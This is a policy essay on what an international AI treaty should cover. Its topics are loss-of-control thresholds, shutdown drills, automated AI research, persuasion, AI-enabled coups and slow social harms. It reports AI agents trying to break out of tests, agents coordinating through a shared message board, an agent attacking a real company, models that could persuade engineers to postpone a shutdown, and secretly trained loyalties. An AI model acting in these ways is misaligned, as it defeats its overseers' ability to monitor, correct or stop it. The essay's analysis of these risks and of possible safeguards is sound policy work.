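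Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs many agents. If 1 agent in 100 tried to break out without these precautions and 1 in 10,000 with them, a developer running 30,000 agents would still see 3 attempts, down from 300. In July, a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 agents later used.

Inclination is also hard to measure because it changes with circumstances. The agents became more reckless when they had impossible tasks, plenty of time to think and encouragement from other agents. A tester who gave one agent a solvable task for an hour might see nothing wrong. Anthropic's incidents add another difficulty, because an agent that attacks a real company after being told that everything is simulated has made a dangerous mistake, but may not be inclined to attack a company when correctly told that it is real.

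Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to judge inclination. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because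 of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review is still a warning for treaty drafters, because if the main reason for thinking a model safe is that it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that reason stops holding as models improve. Anthropic itself acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale.

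An international reviewer should therefore not approve a model just because its developer believes it is well-behaved. Once a model can escape or attack critical systems, the reviewer should assume that some copies will try, and should ask whether the developer could stop them. Evidence that the model is inclined to try could justify stricter conditions, but the developer should have to run the shutdown drill even if the model has a clean record in tests.

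### Whether it is too early for a treaty

There is a reasonable case for leaving loss of control out of a treaty for now. There is no accepted way to measure a model's inclinations, and OpenAI says its own account of the threat from replication isn't mature enough for a threshold. METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the main motive even in the July incident, which outsiders studied unusually closely. A threshold written into a treaty today might measure the wrong thing, and states would be slow to replace it. Developers might also game a fixed test while the real danger lay elsewhere.

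The usual reply is that states can't wait for a catastrophe to settle the matter. With most hazards, governments can learn from a first disaster and prevent the second, but they might not get that chance if people permanently lost control of a model. Fortunately, the July attack left governments able to learn from it, because the agents were trying to raise a test score and OpenAI could still turn them off.

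This reply justifies acting on the parts that people already understand, but not putting an arbitrary number in the treaty. Investigators don't need a theory of why agents misbehave to know that OpenAI left a shared service open, dismissed a warning on 27 June and ran its tests without adequate monitoring. A treaty could require secure sandboxes, monitoring, shutdown drills and prompt warnings to other states without defining misalignment. The reviewer could delay a model until its developer met these requirements.

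An outright refusal is harder to justify while the evidence is this weak. The case for refusal would be strongest for a model that had replicated in a realistic test, could carry out catastrophic attacks, and belonged to a developer that had repeatedly failed to shut it down. For other models, members could start with the power to delay and use the drill results to decide when to refuse.

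## Hazards without an agreed threshold: automated AI research, manipulation and concentration of power

Negotiators know what a test for autonomous replication could look like, but it is harder to say when a model's ability to do AI research, manipulate people or help someone concentrate power becomes too dangerous. Automated AI research is the most urgent of these hazards because it could make all the others arrive sooner. An AI system that improves other AI systems doesn't hurt anyone directly, but if it halves the time a developer needs to build the next model, governments have half as long to prepare for what that model can do in biology or hacking.

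Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Diplomats therefore already treat the subject as international, but they have not agreed on a threshold.

### Google's two levels for automated research

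Google sets two critical levels for automated research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than "historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

Google is concerned that a thief with enough computing power could use a model at the automation level to quickly reach abilities far beyond the company's other critical levels. It recommends stronger protection against theft for such models than for those that pose a biological weapons risk, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

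Neither level would work in a treaty. "Historical rates" doesn't specify which years to use as the baseline. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2023, by 20 points a year from 2024 to 2026, and by 30 points in 2027. The 2027 rate would be triple the 2020–2023 rate but only 50% above the 2024–2026 rate. The acceleration level also describes something that has already happened, so a reviewer couldn't detect it by testing a model before anyone had used it.

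The automation level, by contrast, is precise only to people who work at Google. A regulator in Seoul doesn't know what a Google research team gets done in a week, and Google could change the standard by reorganising its staff. "Any team" might mean at least one team or every team. The cost comparison also depends on what Google pays for its own chips.

These are reasonable standards for a company to apply to itself. Google says it may judge both levels partly from its own rate of progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. An international reviewer would need the same internal information from every developer.

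OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more precise. A model can become Critical for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. A fixed year is a better baseline than "historical rates". But three months at five times the 2024 speed amounts to 15 months of progress, which is late to call in a reviewer.

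A treaty would need a test that could be run on any developer's model. METR published one in 2024, called RE-Bench, with seven problems in AI research engineering that human experts also attempted. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Today's models are far stronger, so the problems would have to be harder, but institutes in any country could use the same design. The design's main weakness is that every problem has a clear score, while much of a researcher's skill is in deciding which problems are worth working on.

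### Conflicting measurements

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that the model does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

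Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these. Until they do, another government has little reason to rely on the 26%.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and the company credited one unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors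 a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Anthropic's and Google's figures conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic measured how much of the work AI does and Google measured how fast the results arrive. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 26 days' worth of the work and does it ten times as fast. Those 26 days shrink to 2.6 and the other 74 don't change, so the project takes 76.6 days, which is about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. But if AI took over 90 days' worth at ten times the speed, the project would take 19 days, which is more than five times as fast.

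The speed-up could thus stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply, although waiting for computing power to run experiments would limit it. A threshold based on the rate of progress, like Google's acceleration level, would then give little warning. Tracking the share of work that AI leads would give earlier warning, provided outsiders measured it and every developer counted tasks the same way.

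### Proposed limits on self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In September, AI Safety Connect and other groups urged governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. They object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify. The Future of Life Institute statement *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits.

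Starting from the companies' own limits is politically sensible, since developers have already accepted them. But the statement contains no proposed figure, and anyone combining Google's "historical rates" with OpenAI's 2024 baseline would first have to choose a common measure. Its most useful demand is that the rules cover internal deployment, because developers would use a model for research before anyone outside the company saw it.

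In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), avoids the measurement problem by proposing that developers be required to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will begin with 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

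Critics consider this far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that models reach a dangerous level six generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is a real delay but still little time to agree and ratify a treaty.

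Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States would probably have to coordinate with China. He would also prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, whereas Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Someone who rejects the pause can still accept Lifland's point about China, which is a strong reason to put any waiting period in a treaty instead of a national law.

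The waiting period would be most useful to an international reviewer as time for testing. The largest laboratory trial of biological uplift lasted eight weeks, which would fit within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. Inspectors could also check compliance fairly easily, because they would only have to examine what one known model had been doing on its developer's computers. By contrast, an analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking research on algorithms around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities.

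The rule would still need careful drafting. If the clock started at the end of training, a developer could use an almost finished version for research during the last three weeks of training. A developer could also present each model as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. A model that repairs a data centre's job-scheduling software is doing routine maintenance, but the repair also speeds up the next training run.

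OpenAI proposed shared thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

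OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. It describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the number depends on how a model divides text into pieces. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 8, while another splits it into 150 pieces and gives each 1 in 4. Both give the whole passage the same probability, 1 in 2³⁰⁰, but their perplexities are 8 and 4.

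A treaty could solve that problem by measuring prediction per character. O'Shei's more serious objection is that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what it will do as an agent with access to other people's systems. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, so a model could become much better at research with little change in its perplexity. At best, perplexity could replace training compute as the trigger for a review.

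OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the right question, but "monitor" needs a definition. At Anthropic, an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to 凤凰网. One government might call that human monitoring, while another might say that AI does the monitoring and people see a tiny sample.

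The waiting period is the best of these proposals for a first treaty, because it sets a clear duty without requiring states to agree on how to measure research ability. States should not make automated research a ground for refusal, because faster progress does not imply any particular number of deaths. They could instead use the measurements to decide how often to test for the other hazards. If the pace of progress doubled, a developer that had submitted its models for testing every four months would have to submit them every two months.

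### How persuasive models are

States disagree about whether manipulation belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice and the Strategic Foresight Group's compact include it, while California's definition leaves it out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Google has what it calls an exploratory level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in severe harm. A doctor who persuades patients to give up smoking also changes beliefs and behaviour, so the definition depends on what counts as severe harm.

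Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest tests of persuasion through conversation, which covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Among some participants surveyed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

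In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured how far conversations with AI models moved voters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

These are large effects for a single conversation. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, 5% of them talk to a model that favours one candidate, and 4% of those switch their vote to that candidate. This would move 20,000 votes and change the margin by 40,000, enough to decide a close election. But researchers recruited the participants in these experiments to have the conversation, while an ordinary voter can close the chat. The other side can also use a model, and the two effects might largely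 cancel out.

Models from 2026 may well be more persuasive than those in either study, though perhaps not because they are larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and that telling it how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than the model's size or tailoring its arguments to the individual. A reviewer that tested only the version a developer submitted could therefore underestimate how persuasive the same model would be after a political campaign trained it a little further.

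### Foreign influence and the policing of speech

Manipulation easily meets the requirement that harm reach other states. A government can run a model on its own computers and use it to talk to voters on another continent, who have no say over the regulator that approved the model. Testing for manipulation is also feasible, since researchers can publish their methods without teaching anyone to make a weapon.

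The problem is that governments would decide what counts as manipulation. Suppose a chatbot tells people about a massacre that their government denies. The government's delegate could argue, perhaps correctly, that the model is changing beliefs on a large scale, in a high-stakes context, and in a way that threatens public order. The reviewer would then have to rule on whether the massacre happened, or the developer might avoid the dispute by stopping the model from discussing the massacre in any country.

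Models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, so a test of persuasive power would penalise a model for being well informed and good at explaining itself. In the same study, the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which suggests one way to separate manipulation from argument. But an international body using this test would have to judge the accuracy of political claims, and it should not have that power.

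A narrower entry could cover the method of manipulation, whatever the message. An institute might ask a model to run 500 fake accounts that pose as residents of a foreign town, and record how often the model agrees. It could repeat the test for opposing political causes without deciding which was right. However, people can already run such accounts with models they have downloaded, so refusing to approve a new model would prevent little. Publishing the results would be more useful, because each country could then decide which models to allow in its own election campaigns.

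Severity is also hard to establish. If false rumours led to a riot that killed 1,000 people, the harm would reach the level suggested for a refusal, but investigators would have to separate the model's influence from that of politicians, newspapers and old grievances. Most harm from manipulation could not be measured against a threshold at all. On current evidence, a reviewer should not be able to refuse a model for being persuasive.

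The treaty should cover one kind of manipulation, but as part of loss of control. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports Yoshua Bengio's warning at a UN event in September that an AI system doesn't have to defeat technical security if it can persuade someone to help it. A model that can't sway an election might still convince an engineer to postpone a shutdown. The reviewer could test for this in its shutdown drills by letting the model message the staff responsible and seeing whether it persuades any of them to delay.

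### Concentration of power

The usual fear about concentration of power is that AI could let a few people control one or more countries without anyone else's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how this could happen. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to follow orders, and some of them refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader no longer needs the people who might refuse. The paper also warns that someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, or deny everyone else access to the most powerful systems.

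OpenAI acknowledges that the danger could come from both companies and governments. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way", as quoted by TechRadar. In policy recommendations published the same month, the company listed misuse by governments among the risks to monitor, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026).

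A capability test before release can't detect the risk that a model will concentrate power, because that risk depends on who has access to the model. Suppose two countries buy the same model, with the same test score, to plan police patrols. In one, a court reviews the plans and opposition parties use the model to check them. In the other, only the president's office has access, and it uses the model to track protesters.

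Tests for loss of control might even favour models that would help someone seize power. Those tests reward a model that follows instructions, accepts correction and never acts on its own judgment. A president planning a coup would want all these qualities. Developers could train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, but someone would still have to decide which orders are illegal, and that is hard if the president has just dismissed the judges.

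Secret loyalties are the most testable part. One institute could secretly train a practice model to favour a person's interests whenever that person's name comes up, and other institutes could look for the loyalty. If they found such loyalties reliably, the treaty could require developers to submit their models to the same tests. But failing to find a loyalty would be only weak evidence that a model has none, because its trigger may be one that no tester would think to try.

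Even with a good test for concentration of power, the governments voting on whether to list it would have a conflict of interest. If a treaty had 100 members and required a two-thirds majority to add a hazard, 34 governments that use AI to monitor their opponents and want to continue could block the entry. If the entry passed, any government could use it against a rival. Every frontier model gives its developer some power over the people who depend on it, so a state that wanted to keep out an American or Chinese company could always cite this hazard as a reason.

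An international reviewer could also concentrate power. If approval costs $20 million in tests and staff, a company with revenue of $50 billion can easily afford it, but a university or start-up may give up. The treaty could reduce this effect by basing fees on revenue and by reviewing only models that meet its trigger. It could do less to limit the power of the United States and China, whose cooperation everyone else would need.

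Some safeguards don't require anyone to judge a model. States could require developers to record who can change a model's instructions, have more than one person approve changes, and let outside auditors inspect the records. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly in September that countries must be able to audit models and not "depend on a handful of private actors" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Such audits would be more effective against a company than against a government that controls the auditors.

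### Harms that build up slowly

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that company frameworks are too narrow. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic events and the misuse of advanced abilities, and leave out long-term effects such as weaker democratic norms and large-scale discrimination. The researchers' first draft, from November 2024, also used categories based on capability. They widened it after workshops with outside experts because they had concluded that the most likely insidious risks come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical areas of life.

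The final version has eight categories. Four also appear in other lists: weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four are deception, toxicity (which includes child sexual abuse material), discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

Slow harms are hard to detect in a test, even when they are measurable in principle. Suppose banks ordinarily reject 20% of loan applications from a minority group, and a model would wrongly raise that rate to 20.5%. In a test with 1,000 applications, the model would reject about 5 more than expected, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 13. Over 100 million applications, the same error would deny loans to 500,000 people.

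A test with 100,000 applications would probably reveal the discrimination, and the regulator where the bank operates is usually the one who should act on it. No test, however large, would show whether people will stop trusting the news after ten years of living with AI, or whether junior doctors who rely on a model will fail to learn to diagnose patients themselves. These effects depend on how people adapt to AI, which they won't yet have done when the reviewer makes its decision.

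Raman and colleagues' definition would also cause difficulties in a treaty because it is broad enough to include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". A conservative government might object to a model that treats same-sex marriage as ordinary, and a liberal government might object to one that doesn't. The researchers offer guidance to companies and governments, and say explicitly that they don't draw red lines. Their argument that large social harms deserve thresholds is sound, but it doesn't follow that one state should be able to stop another state's model because of such harms.

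### Whether a longer list would sink the treaty

The practical objection to adding these hazards is that the most important states would leave. In his September speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. His government might still accept international tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, which threaten Americans too. It would be much less likely to accept a foreign veto on grounds of discrimination or social norms. Without the United States, the reviewer would have no authority over most frontier developers.

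Bengio and colleagues had no power to refuse anything, but they still limited the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to complement the work of the UN's scientific panel, they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered.

However, a list of risks can also be too short to attract member countries. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power, and called fair access to computing power and data essential for developing countries. A treaty that covered only the dangers that worry the United States might look to the Indian or Kenyan government like a way of protecting rich countries while leaving poorer ones dependent on them. If such governments stayed out, a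 developer whose model had been refused could still offer it in any large market outside the treaty.

The two groups of states want different things, so the treaty could offer something to each. A short list of grounds for refusing a release would suit the states that host developers. The other states could get a right to information. For example, developers might have to publish yearly figures, country by country, on how people use their models in courts, hiring and elections, and give independent researchers the data to check them. The figures would show a government where dependence was growing while it could still change its own laws, without stopping any model from being released. They would also give negotiators better evidence than they have now if they later wanted to lengthen the list.
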